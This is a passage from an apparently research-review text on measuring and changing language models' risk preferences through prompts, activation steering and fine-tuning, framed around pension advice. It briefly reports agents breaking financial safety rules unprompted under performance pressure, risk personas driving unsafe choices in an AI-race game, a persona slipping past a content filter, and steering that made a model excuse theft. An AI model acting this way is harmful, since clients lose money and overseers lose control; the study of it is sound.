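Post-training may also affect each developer's models differently. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Tuning made Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen more likely to follow personal preferences, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow cultural norms. The questions weren't about risk, but the results show that similar kinds of training can move models in opposite directions.

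Measuring a model's risk preference after each stage of training would give a clearer answer. Outside researchers can't do this with most commercial models because developers don't release intermediate versions. They could do it with Olmo, whose published snapshots Ge and colleagues have already tested on gambles.

Even if post-training makes a model avoid gambles, it may still handle money carelessly. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models as agents in simulated economic settings. The models broke safety rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of cases. Some violations occurred without any unsafe request from the user. Some agents followed the rules at first but began to break them as the pressure to perform increased.

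## Changing risk preferences without retraining

A pension provider might want the same language model to advise a cautious client of 60 and an adventurous one of 25. Training a separate version for each kind of client would be expensive, but the provider could adjust one model while it answers. The easiest way is to put the client's risk preference in the prompt. A provider that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can also change the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the provider can switch to another client's preference immediately.

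### Stating a risk preference

*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) tested the most direct kind of instruction, using prompts that began with phrases such as "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual". Versions of GPT, Gemini and Llama answered an investor questionnaire, and all three followed the instruction. Their average risk scores were close to 10 for a risk-averse investor, close to 20 for a risk-neutral one and in the high 30s for a risk-seeking one.

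The instruction also changed answers about the investor's time horizon, though it didn't mention one. GPT gave investors a longer horizon as their risk tolerance rose, Gemini gave risk-seeking investors a short one, and Llama's answers hardly changed. The horizon matters because, as Mikaelson and colleagues point out, a series of well-balanced risky bets can be a cautious strategy over the long run. An instruction that gives only a level of risk leaves other details, such as the time horizon, up to the model.

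A questionnaire is an easy test, since a model can pass it by repeating the instruction in other words. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, used Holt and Laury's price list instead. They told ten models, including GPT-5 and Grok 3, to be either "a highly cautious and risk-avoiding individual" or an adventure-seeking one who loves risks. The models then gave the number of the first row in which they would choose the risky option, and the researchers repeated each version 35 times. Their measure, the manipulability of risk aversion (MoRA), is

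MoRA = D(HL_avoiding, HL_loving)

where each HL is a list of ten numbers, one for each row, averaged over the 35 answers, and D is the distance between the two lists.

Risk preferences shifted substantially in eight of the ten models. Llama 3.1 8B barely responded, though 138 of its 450 requests produced unusable answers. DeepSeek-chat took more risk under the cautious instruction. MoRA is a distance and can't be negative, so it can't by itself distinguish a model that follows its instructions from one that does the opposite. Mazyaki and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for other measures.

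MoRA also gives higher scores to models that exaggerate. If A counts as 0 and B as 1, a model that goes from six safe choices to four scores about 1.4, while one that goes from nine to none scores 3. But the second model would take the risky option even in the first row, where that option pays an average of $0.48 and the safe one pays an average of $1.64. Few clients who call themselves adventurous would want a model to do that. A better measure would compare the model's choices with those of a client who fits the description.

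Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to Holt and Laury's human averages under most instructions. It would therefore suit an average client fairly well but give nearly the same answers to everyone else.

Producing intermediate levels of risk-taking requires careful wording. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight candidate descriptions in a foraging game with a predator and compared them with other formats, including labels such as "a moderately risk-tolerant person". It chose descriptions that combine an opinion about risk with an intention, such as "you lean toward the safer option", because these produced a broad range of behaviour. A pension provider could similarly measure the certainty equivalent that each wording produces and choose the wording whose certainty equivalent is closest to the client's.

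### Asking the model to be rational

Sometimes the aim is to make a model's choices more consistent, not more cautious or bold. Bini and colleagues tried this with their twelve models from 2022 to 2024. They began the prompt by telling the model to think of itself as either a rational investor who uses expected utility or a real-world retail investor. On three questions about prospect theory, they also combined the rational role with either a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility or a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described.

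The table shows the changes in percentage points. The first two rows cover all six preference questions, and the last two cover only the three on prospect theory.

| Added text | Compared with | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational investor | Original prompt | +4.3 | −4.1 |
| Retail investor | Original prompt | −3.9 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Rational investor and four-step procedure | Rational investor alone | −9.9 (not significant) | +8.7 (not significant) |
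| Rational investor and summary of prospect theory | Rational investor alone | −28.7 | +20.4 |

Only the single-sentence correction worked, and its effect was small for models that often gave irrational answers to more than half of the questions. The procedure had no reliable effect, and the summary made the models considerably less rational.

Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information overloads the models. Alternatively, the summary may make the models more likely to give the typical human answers because it describes them in detail. Naming the experiment had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120B in Bose's framing test. Testing a summary of the same length without the human answers would help separate the two explanations.

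It is also unclear why the single sentence worked. The rational role made models 6.6 points more likely to report high confidence and 11.4 points more likely to report analytical reasoning. After Bini and colleagues accounted for these reports, the effect of the role almost disappeared, which they take as evidence that it works through confidence and reasoning. However, their answer template asked for the choice before the confidence and type of reasoning, so the models may have been justifying choices they had already made.

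Even if this prompt worked perfectly, it wouldn't match a model's risk preferences to a client's, because expected utility allows any degree of risk aversion. The four-step procedure, for example, requires a utility function that implies risk aversion but doesn't specify how much. Whether a model should correct its human biases at all is a separate question.

### Side effects of instructions

An instruction about risk can change decisions that should not depend on risk preference. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, however cautious you are, because bidding less can only make you miss a purchase worth making, while bidding more can only make you pay more than the item is worth. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models bid 2.67 below this value on average without a persona and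 4.71 below it with a risk-averse one. A risk-seeking persona made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid 8.40 too high. The risk-averse persona also raised the error rate from 4.2% to about 18.8% in a matching procedure where ranking the options honestly is the best strategy.

A mild instruction can also have a large effect. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a gambling game as people with different amounts of money. The rich persona had $10,000 and instructions to preserve wealth. The poor persona had $50 and instructions to "take calculated risks". It played 34 times as long as the rich one and described its strategy as risk-seeking in 85% of rounds. The balance and the instructions changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

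Instructions that don't mention risk can also change a model's risk preferences. Hartley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's prospect-theory parameters by prompting it with different levels of the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion. A company that asks for a more outgoing assistant may therefore change the assistant's risk preferences by accident.

### Steering the activations

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's activations, so it doesn't rely on the model's interpretation of an instruction. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Haijiang Yan and Thomas Griffiths describe a way to find such a vector. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.

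They first measured the model's preferences from its choices. Each gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, with different probabilities. The model chose between two gambles, the winner stayed, and a new random gamble replaced the loser. The prompt contained no record of earlier choices, and the order of the options was random. If π is the attractiveness of a gamble to the model, the method assumes that

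P(new gamble wins) = π(new) / (π(new) + π(current))

The model should therefore choose a gamble 75% of the time when it is three times as attractive as the alternative. Over many rounds, the model also keeps each gamble for a share of the time proportional to that gamble's π. This technique is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. Zhu and colleagues used 3,000 choices to map how attractive the model found each mixture of probabilities.

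They then looked for activations that track this map. They showed the model one gamble at a time, asked for a one-word judgment of its appeal, and recorded the activations in different layers. They predicted each gamble's attractiveness from these activations using Lasso regression, which sets the coefficients of less useful activations to zero. The coefficients, scaled to length 1, form the steering vector h_A.

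In the last step, they added a multiple of this vector at one layer, for every token, while the model processed a new question:

h_S = h + c·h_A

Here h is the original activation, h_S is the steered one, and c sets the strength and direction. A positive c should make the model more risk-seeking and a negative c more risk-averse. Zhu and colleagues used values from −900 to 900.

They compared this vector with two others. One came from the same regression, but used the certainty equivalents that the model gave when asked for the most it would pay. The other was the average difference in activations between words such as "gamble" and "peril" and words such as "safety" and "prudence".

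The test used two choices, an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000 and a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5, and then the same two with losses instead of gains. Both regression-based vectors shifted the model's choices in the intended direction, while the vector from the word lists had little effect. Zhu and colleagues plot these shifts but don't give exact figures, so the shifts are hard to compare with the effect of an instruction.

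Zhu and colleagues tested steering on only four choices and used the same four to select the layer where it worked best, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would be on new gambles. The best layers were close to the model's output, with layer 39 best for both regression-based vectors. The test prompt they print lists the gamble as option A, and they don't report swapping the options, so some of the shift could be a preference for the letter A.

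The method also failed on a smaller model. Gemma 2 2B always chose the risky option in the four test choices, and steering made almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect. That explains why a positive c changed nothing, but not why a negative c had so little effect, since the model could still have become more cautious.

The vector may partly represent how attractive an offer is, not just risk preference. A gamble with a 90% chance of $100 is attractive to almost anyone, so the map reflects average payoffs as well as risk. Comparing only gambles with the same average payoff would make it clearer what the vector represents.

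### Transfer to other tasks

Zhu and colleagues next had the model rate the riskiness of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, from 1 to 7. Steering changed these ratings, and the vector based on the model's choices worked better than the other two. Steering worked best at layer 8 for this task, compared with layer 39 for the earlier one. Because each layer has its own vector, the method works for both tasks, but this result doesn't show that a single adjustment would control both.

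The vectors for early layers also depend heavily on how the researchers measured the preference. The vectors from choices and from stated certainty equivalents were fairly similar in the last layers, with a correlation of 0.64 at layer 41. The correlation was 0.04 at layer 10 and −0.63 at layer 1.

Steering also changed the text the model wrote. With a negative c, it completed a sentence about stealing a cable television connection with "is not ethical". With a positive c, it called the theft "a slightly more minor offense" than some others. Zhu and colleagues count this as successful transfer, but it would be a serious side effect for a pension provider that only wanted the model to be more willing to recommend shares.

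A broader test suggests that transfer between behavioural tasks is weak. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors in nine ways for four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with the balloon game and a game in which players decide how many cards to turn over at the risk of a loss. They also gave the models a personality test and a questionnaire about risky activities.

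The table shows the median effects, each divided by the standard deviation of the effects of random vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues count an effect as real only if this ratio is larger than about 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the specific game | 6.2 | 6.9 on the personality test, 33.4 on the risk questionnaire |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
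| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions of people changed how the models described themselves but not how they played, even at higher strengths. The methods ranked in a similar order when the researchers used prompts instead of vectors. A provider that checks an adjustment only with a questionnaire could therefore wrongly believe it has changed the model's choices. This also makes the questionnaire results for GPT, Gemini and Llama weaker evidence about behaviour.

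Vectors from the model's own choices, the closest equivalent to Zhu and colleagues' method, had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other game. Vectors from instructions seemed to influence both behaviour and self-reports, but only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed superficial cues. In both games, taking more risk means choosing a larger number of cards or pumps, so a vector can appear to increase risk-taking when it only favours larger numbers.

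The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Zhu and colleagues tested transfer to ratings and text, not to a second game. They also didn't compare their vectors with random ones. In people, too, behaviour in one risk task only weakly predicts behaviour in another, so there may be no single internal setting that controls risk-taking across tasks.

### Precision, persistence and misuse

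In principle, steering allows finer control than an instruction, because c can take any value. *Sparks of Rationality* compared the two by inducing emotions such as fear through either the prompt or the activations. Fear prompts often made models extremely risk-averse, and Qwen 3 8B almost stopped gambling in some settings. But in the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, prompting sometimes gave cleaner results than steering. Zhu and colleagues also didn't match values of c to certainty equivalents, so a provider wouldn't know which value of c suits a client with a CRRA coefficient of 0.5.

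Prompting and steering could fail for different reasons over a long conversation. An instruction given at the start may have less influence as the user writes more. Steering acts on every token with the same strength, but a vector that suits a choice between gambles may not suit a later question about a mortgage. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Mazyaki and colleagues tested long conversations, though a provider could do so by repeating a price list after fifty messages. Zhu and colleagues also didn't check whether steering harms the model's other abilities.

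The choice of method often depends on access to the model. Steering requires the model's weights, which customers don't have for most of the strongest models. They can still write instructions, provide examples or, where the developer allows it, pay for further training. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compares these three approaches.

Anyone who can write a model's prompt can also make the model reckless. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had models play a simplified race to develop AI, in which they could choose unsafe actions. Moving from the lowest to the highest of six risk personas raised the share of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among 341 people who played the same kind of game, scores on an earlier risk task had almost no correlation with unsafe choices (−0.015). The personas therefore acted more like orders to play safely or unsafely,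 and didn't imitate the differences between cautious and bold people.

Filters and training offer only limited protection. In the gambling study with GPT-4.1, Microsoft's content filter blocked a persona called Explorer but allowed the poor persona that kept gambling. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, the most heavily tuned Mistral model did resist instructions to love risk. Such a model would be harder for a fraudster to misuse, but it would also ignore a client who has good reasons to hold shares.

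## Training a model towards a chosen risk preference

An instruction to be cautious works only while it is in the prompt. A pension provider that wants a lasting preference can train it into the model's weights. A common method, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The provider could keep one model and load one set of additional weights for the cautious client of 60 and another for the adventurous client of 25.

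The result depends heavily on the training data. Researchers have trained models on statements about risk, choices calculated from a utility function, and records of people's choices.

### Training on statements about risk

Liu and colleagues wanted Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B to choose differently for different personas, because both models had given almost everyone the same prospect-theory parameters. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. For each pair, the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

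loss = ln(1 + exp(−b·m))

m = ln[P(better) / P₀(better)] − ln[P(worse) / P₀(worse)]

Here P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the better answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the worse answer. At the start, m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the better answer becomes twice as likely and the worse answer half as likely, m rises to about 1.39.

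The constant b controls how far the model moves from the original. If b is 1, this change cuts the loss to 0.22, and going further lowers it only a little. If b is 0.1, the loss is still 0.63, so training keeps pushing the two answers' probabilities apart. (Papers usually call this constant β, but it is unrelated to the risk-aversion coefficient β.) The loss depends only on how the two answers compare, so it can fall even when both become less likely, provided the worse one's probability falls more.

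To build the pairs, Liu and colleagues had a model label each of their 400 personas as risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse. They then took statements from a collection by Perez and colleagues (2023) and paired one that fitted the label with one that didn't. The prompt describes the persona and asks for something this person would say. For a risk-seeking persona, the better answer might be "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and the worse one a statement in favour of safer options.

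Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on new personas that covered four combinations of preferences. One persona, Marcus, is a poker player who protects his winnings when he is ahead but takes large risks when he is behind. The table shows Llama's average parameters before and after training.

| Persona's preference | Exponent on gains | Exponent on losses | Loss aversion (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
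| Seeks risk in gains and losses | 1.208 → 1.213 | 1.140 → 1.241 | 0.42 → 0.16 |
| Seeks risk in gains, avoids it in losses | 1.219 → 1.223 | 1.150 → 1.077 | 0.53 → 0.74 |
| Avoids risk in gains, seeks it in losses | 1.215 → 1.215 | 1.209 → 1.253 | 0.31 → 0.13 |
| Avoids risk in gains and losses | 1.220 → 1.212 | 1.193 → 1.122 | 0.32 → 0.55 |

Every parameter moved in the direction Liu and colleagues wanted, but the exponent on gains barely changed. In OLMo, it changed by about 0.0001, which would alter the value of a $130 gamble by less than 10 cents. OLMo's loss parameters also moved much less than Llama's. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed the same in both models, so the training did no obvious damage. But it left much of Llama's default risk preference in place. Even for the most cautious personas, the trained Llama has an exponent on gains of 1.21, which implies risk seeking,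 and a λ of 0.55, which gives losses less weight than gains.

It isn't clear that the changes for losses are improvements either. Liu and colleagues wanted a larger exponent on losses for personas who seek risk in losses. But in prospect theory, a larger exponent makes people less willing to gamble on losses, because large losses become worse relative to small ones. Ignoring probability distortion, Llama's exponents for the boldest personas imply that before training it would accept a certain loss of up to $54 to avoid an even chance of losing $100, and after training up to $57. λ makes no difference here because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

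The conclusion reverses if Liu and colleagues fitted the parameters with the formula printed in their paper, which treats a utility as an amount of money. The same gamble would then be as bad as a certain loss of $40 before training and only $24 afterwards, so the bold personas would indeed have become bolder. The models' choices would show whether they did, but the paper reports only the fitted parameters.

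A more basic problem is that the labels come from the same question on which Llama classified nearly every woman as risk-averse. Training on such labels rewards a model for giving cautious statements to women, so it can reinforce a stereotype but not correct it. Language models also wrote the personas and the statements, so the training data contains no real person's preferences.

The test doesn't reveal this circularity, because the new personas' descriptions include their attitudes to risk. Emma, an accountant, "prefers to avoid risks in any decision", so a model can choose suitably for her without inferring anything from her age or sex. Avoiding the circularity would require labels that come from the people themselves, such as from their answers to a price list.

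The training may still have taught the models to respond more to descriptions. The labels don't distinguish between gains and losses, yet after training, Llama's choices about losses differed more than before between gamblers like Marcus and people who are bold only with gains. Probably the original model already linked such descriptions to different choices, and the training strengthened the link.

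### Training on a utility function

Buchanan and Foster need no labels for personas. The principal chooses a value of β, the risk-aversion coefficient in their portfolio formula, and the formula determines how strongly the model should favour each portfolio. With β* as the chosen value, the target gap between the logits for A and B is

Δz* = κ[Δμ − β*Δ(σ² + μ²)]

and the loss is the average of (Δz − Δz*)² over all the training pairs, where Δz is the model's actual gap. If the model favours A too strongly, training lowers the logit for A relative to the logit for B, and if it favours A too weakly, training raises it. In practice, Buchanan and Foster let large errors count in proportion to their size instead of their square.

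They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two targets, 0.0001 (close to risk-neutral) and 0.0045 (moderately risk-averse). The earlier example offered a choice between a 6% return with a 10% standard deviation and a 9% return with a 25% standard deviation. If κ is 1, a model at the first target would choose the riskier portfolio about 95% of the time, and a model at the second would choose it about 61% of the time. The original Llama would choose it about 48% of the time.

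On portfolio pairs left out of the training, the two versions had β values of 0.000087 and 0.004560, with standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017. Both targets fall just outside the 95% confidence intervals calculated from these standard errors, which run from about 0.000081 to 0.000093 and from 0.004527 to 0.004593, although Buchanan and Foster write that the targets lie within them. The differences from the targets have little practical importance, since the larger one is worth about 0.03 percentage points of return in the example.

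Much of the change was in κ, which measures how strongly a model acts on its preference. Presenting the portfolios in a compact format had already lowered the original Llama's β to about 0.0002, almost the same as the first target. But its κ was only 0.02, so it would have chosen the riskier portfolio in the example about 51% of the time, compared with 95% after training. A principal has to choose κ as well as β, because κ determines how often the model departs from the preference.

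Matching the utility function was not enough to make the model consistent. In a first attempt, Buchanan and Foster trained mainly on the target gaps. Both versions reached the right β, but adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed their odds between the other two more than before training. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for several kinds of inconsistency, such as favouring one of two identical portfolios or reacting to an inferior third portfolio. The table compares the two attempts, and a perfect score in the last three columns is 1.

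| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | β | κ | Identical options | Transitivity | Added third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0091 | 0.04 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Target 0.0045, first attempt | 0.0045 | 0.66 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.587 |
| Target 0.0045, with penalties | 0.0046 | 0.72 | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 |
| Target 0.0001, first attempt | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.606 | 1.000 | 0.355 |
| Target 0.0001, with penalties | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

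With the penalties, the third-option score was better than the original's for the nearly risk-neutral target and worse for the risk-averse one. But the score understates the trained models' consistency relative to the original's, because it also falls when κ rises. Once the effect is divided by κ, the third option moves the original Llama's comparison by about 4 percentage points of return, the risk-averse version's by 0.6 and the nearly risk-neutral version's by 0.1. Both trained versions are therefore more consistent than the original.

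The scores show that training can make the model more consistent, but they are weak evidence of a general improvement because the penalties covered the same properties that the tests measure. Two other scores fell. In the final risk-averse version, 5 of 120 sequences of preferences ended in a cycle. In the final nearly risk-neutral version, the continuity score dropped from 1.000 to 0.933 because in two tests the model never passed through indifference as a portfolio gradually improved.

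The test portfolios also all fall within the range of the training pairs, which cover returns from 2% to 26% and standard deviations from 10% to 80%. Buchanan and Foster report no results for the trained models with a reworded prompt or with reasoning before the answer. Either change greatly altered the original Llama's β, so testing the trained models in these ways would show whether they have learned a preference about portfolios or a response to one particular question.

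Errors in the target also matter more when training is accurate. Buchanan and Foster chose their two values, but a pension provider would have to estimate β from a client's answers. Because a single behavioural task measures a person's risk preference poorly, a model could reproduce the estimate to four decimal places and still be far from what the client wants.

### Prompts, examples and two kinds of training

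*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compares several ways to change the risk preferences of six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. As in Buchanan and Foster's experiment, a utility function determines the right answers, but here each choice is between two lotteries. For example, one lottery might offer a 60% chance of $500 and a 40% chance of $200, and the other a 30% chance of $1,000 and a 70% chance of $50. The answers include a little noise to imitate someone who sometimes picks the less attractive option.

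The researchers first put up to 40 of these choices in the prompt and asked the models to apply the same attitude to risk to a new one. Accuracy on new lotteries didn't improve with more examples, and changing the prompt didn't help. The models tested were small and date from 2024 or early 2025, so a stronger model might infer the pattern. Instructions to be cautious or aggressive did change the models' scores on an investor questionnaire, but the researchers didn't test whether those instructions produced the target choices between lotteries.

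They then trained the models in two ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* raises the probability of the correct letter. DPO raises the ratio of its probability to the other letter's, compared with that ratio in the original model. The table shows the six models' average accuracy on lotteries left out of training. The second column illustrates each target with its certainty equivalent for an even chance of $200 or $800, which pays $500 on average. Noise in the answers makes perfect accuracy impossible, so the last column gives the accuracy of the target function itself.

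| Target | Value of the gamble | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA, r = 1 | $400 | 83% | 90% | 94% |
| CRRA, r = 0.71 | $429 | 84% | 90% | 97% |
| CRRA, r = −5 | $713 | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| CARA, mild | $482 | 79% | 92% | 99% |
| CARA, strong | $286 | 80% | 89% | 99% |
| Prospect theory, reference point $500 | $430 | 83% | 89% | 95% |

DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. The difference was largest for some models with CARA targets. With the mild CARA target, supervised fine-tuning left the base version of Llama 3.1 8B at 60%, not far above guessing, while DPO brought it to 88%.

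The advantage may say little about the value of training on comparisons. When the only possible answers are A and B, raising the probability of one necessarily lowers the other. If g is the logit for the correct letter minus the logit for the other, and g₀ is the same gap in the original model, the two losses are

supervised fine-tuning: ln(1 + exp(−g))

DPO: ln(1 + exp(−b(g − g₀)))

These have almost the same form. With enough training, supervised fine-tuning would reproduce the target chooser's probabilities, including its occasional mistakes. With b below 1, as is common, DPO would widen the gaps and make the model more decisive than the chooser it imitates. That raises accuracy when the model samples its answers at a temperature of 0.7, as it did here. Supervised fine-tuning may also simply have needed more training.

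Accuracy also can't show whether a model has learned one risk preference instead of a similar one. The prospect-theory target and the CRRA target with r = 0.71 give the example gamble almost the same value, so a model trained for one would often give the right answer for the other. A model could also score well on the r = −5 target by comparing only the two top payoffs, because a chooser this fond of risk cares almost entirely about the largest prize. Fitting β or r to the trained model's choices and comparing the estimate with the target, as Buchanan and Foster did, would be more informative.

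### Training on people's choices

A model trained on a utility function can learn only the pattern that the function's formula describes. Records of human choices can include patterns that no formula captures, as well as gambles described in words.

Marantz and Plonsky, in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, used 1,000 choices between lotteries described in words. A language model had turned numerical lotteries into short descriptions with no exact payoffs or probabilities. In one pair, option A is described as offering consistency but no surprisingly high rewards, and option B as suiting people who enjoy the chance of a larger gain. An average of 31 people answered each question, and their bonus depended on the outcome of the lottery they chose. The models had to predict the share of people who chose option A.

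In the original numbers behind that pair, option A pays 1 for certain, while option B pays 5 with a probability of 0.23 and otherwise 2. B always pays more, so anyone who saw the numbers should take it, but someone who read only the descriptions could reasonably prefer A. A model trained on these choices therefore learns how people respond to a description, which depends on how they interpret it as well as on their risk preferences.

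Marantz and Plonsky used 900 questions for training and the other 100 for testing. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted shares, where lower is better, and how often each method correctly predicted which option more people chose.

| Method | Mean squared error | Correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on choices described in words and in numbers | 0.0110 | 88% |
| GPT-4o trained on choices described in words | 0.0121 | 87% |
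| Small neural network using numerical summaries of the text | 0.0138 | 89% |
| DeBERTa, an older language model, trained on choices described in words | 0.0162 | 92% |
| Language model that answers as a participant, without fine-tuning | 0.0170 | 87% |
| Predictions from features based on a psychological theory | 0.0395 | 73% |

The best version of GPT-4o was typically off by about 10 percentage points, compared with 13 for the model that simply answered as a participant. The gain is modest, but little more may be possible because samples of 31 people differ by chance. These differences alone produce a mean squared error of about 0.008 if the population is evenly split, and somewhat less if most people agree. With only 100 test questions, the smaller differences in the table could also be due to chance.

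Most of GPT-4o's advantage over the small neural network came from lopsided questions, where fewer than 20% or more than 80% of people chose A. GPT-4o's error was about half the network's on those questions, and the two did equally well on the rest. Training mainly helped GPT-4o predict the size of the majority. The untrained model predicted which option the majority chose correctly just as often as the trained one.

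Theory was more useful when people saw the numbers. After training on the rest of a large collection of numerical gambles, GPT-4o had an error of 0.0104 on 104 test questions. A model called BEAST-GB had a slightly lower error, about 0.009. It combines machine learning with a psychological theory in which people consider expected values but also imagine a few possible outcomes, sometimes in a biased way. For gambles with stated odds, a model that uses a theory of human choice can therefore match or beat a much larger one that learns from examples alone.

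Marantz and Plonsky cite two other models as accurate predictors of human choices in numerical tasks. One is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues (2024) present as a foundation model of human cognition, meaning a single model for many psychological tasks. The other is Arithmetic-GPT, by Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), who also developed the steering method described in the previous section. They trained a language model to do arithmetic and found that it could predict people's choices about risk and about waiting for money. This suggests that human choices are predictable partly from calculations with payoffs and odds, so a model can predict many of them without having learned much about how people feel about risk.

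For a pension adviser, the bigger limitation is that these data describe groups. Each participant in Marantz and Plonsky's study answered only five questions, too few to reveal a stable personal preference. A model trained on these data might predict that 60% of people take a certain gamble, but not whether a particular client would. If it sampled its answers from that prediction, it would take the gamble 60% of the time for everyone, including people who would never take it. Predicting individual choices requires training data with many choices from the same person, or at least a record that links each choice to the person's circumstances and earlier answers.

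### From lotteries to real decisions

A pension provider needs a model that recommends suitable investments to a client with a mortgage, two children and an uncertain job. Training a model on choices between lotteries helps only if the preference it learns carries over to such decisions. Existing tests use tasks similar to the training data, so they provide little evidence that it does.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* includes the broadest set of these tests. When the DPO-trained models chose among four lotteries instead of two, their average accuracy was between 75% and 87%, depending on the target. Guessing would give 25%, so the models had learned more than a habit of picking A or B. But their accuracy was further below the maximum possible than with two lotteries, by as much as 17 points for the target with r = −5.

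On the investor questionnaire, where bolder answers score higher, the six models scored between 23 and 28 before training and between 28 and 31 after training with r = −5. Training with r = 1 lowered the scores by less than 2 points. For the instruction-tuned Llama, an aggressive prompt raised the score to 42, while training with r = −5 raised it only to 29. A prompt can change how a model describes itself without changing what it chooses, so this difference doesn't mean that prompts change decisions more than training does.

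A second questionnaire showed that the effect depended on the type of risk. Respondents rate 30 risky activities in five areas, including money, health and ethics, by how likely they are to do each one and how risky it seems. The researchers gave it to Qwen 2.5 7B and three trained versions. The version trained with r = −5 scored highest on willingness to take financial risks, but the versions differed less in the other areas. This is mostly good for a pension provider, which wants a client to hold more shares but not to take more risks with their health. Zhu and colleagues' steering vectors, by contrast, had changed the model's text about theft as well as its choices in gambles.

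The same version also rated the activities as less risky, which is more worrying. A client who is willing to take risks still needs an accurate account of them. If training makes a model bolder by lowering its estimates of risk, the model will give that client wrong information along with suitable recommendations. An adviser trained this way should therefore have to estimate the probability of a loss separately from recommending an investment, so that its operator can check whether training has shifted the estimates.

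Neither Liu and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster, nor *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* tested a trained model on a realistic financial task. There are reasons to doubt that the trained preference would carry over to one. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, the effect of the strongest steering vectors hardly carried over from one game to another. GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly risk-neutral with game tokens but strongly risk-averse with a teachers' pension fund, and training only on game tokens might not remove that difference.

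A simple first test of transfer is the common version of Gneezy and Potters' investment task, in which someone with a CRRA coefficient of 0.5 stakes a third of the money. A model trained on pairs of lotteries with that coefficient should do the same, even if it has never seen the task. A harder test could use the financial prompts that people wrote for Choukhmane and colleagues. Models trained with higher coefficients should advise the same person to invest less in shares, while their advice about expensive debt should hardly change. They should also follow a client's stated preference when it differs from the one they were trained on.

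## Whether a model should copy human risk preferences

A developer that can train a model towards a chosen risk preference still has to choose one. One option is to copy people, but their choices include mistakes as well as considered caution. Whether a model should reproduce the mistakes depends on what the model is for.

### Simulating, advising and choosing

Suppose a pension saver loses money every time the market falls by 20%, because she sells her shares then and buys them back once prices have recovered.

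A model used to simulate people should reproduce what they actually do, including their inconsistency and the differences between them. For example, a pension provider might use a model to forecast how many savers will sell in the next crash. If the model predicts that savers will wisely hold on, but many sell, the provider may not have enough cash ready to pay them.

If the model advises her, it should serve her own aims. It should tell her what selling has cost her and what holding through a crash would involve, and leave the decision to her. It also needs to predict her behavior accurately, because a risky portfolio that she sells in every crash may serve her worse than a cautious one that she keeps.

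Choosing for her is harder because nobody reviews each trade. A model that copies her habit will automatically sell at the bottom of the market, while one that refuses to sell overrules her about her own money. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems*, an introduction to a series of reports on AI systems that act for people, warns that a system with a reckless attitude to risk could be a significant threat, even if it got that attitude from its user. The provider can reduce the problem by asking her, while markets are calm, what the model should do when they fall, although her wishes may still conflict with other people's interests.

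A high score for human likeness is desirable in a tool that forecasts people's choices, but it may be a reason for concern in a program that trades.

### Which choices are errors

An adviser has to decide which of a client's choices express a preference and which are errors. The usual standard is expected utility theory, which rests on a few axioms about consistent choice. Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that one can read such axioms as descriptions of how people choose or as recommendations. Transitivity is probably false as a description, but a good case can be made for it as a requirement of rationality. Hardly anyone would want an adviser to respect cyclic preferences, since a trader could exploit them by charging the client for each swap.

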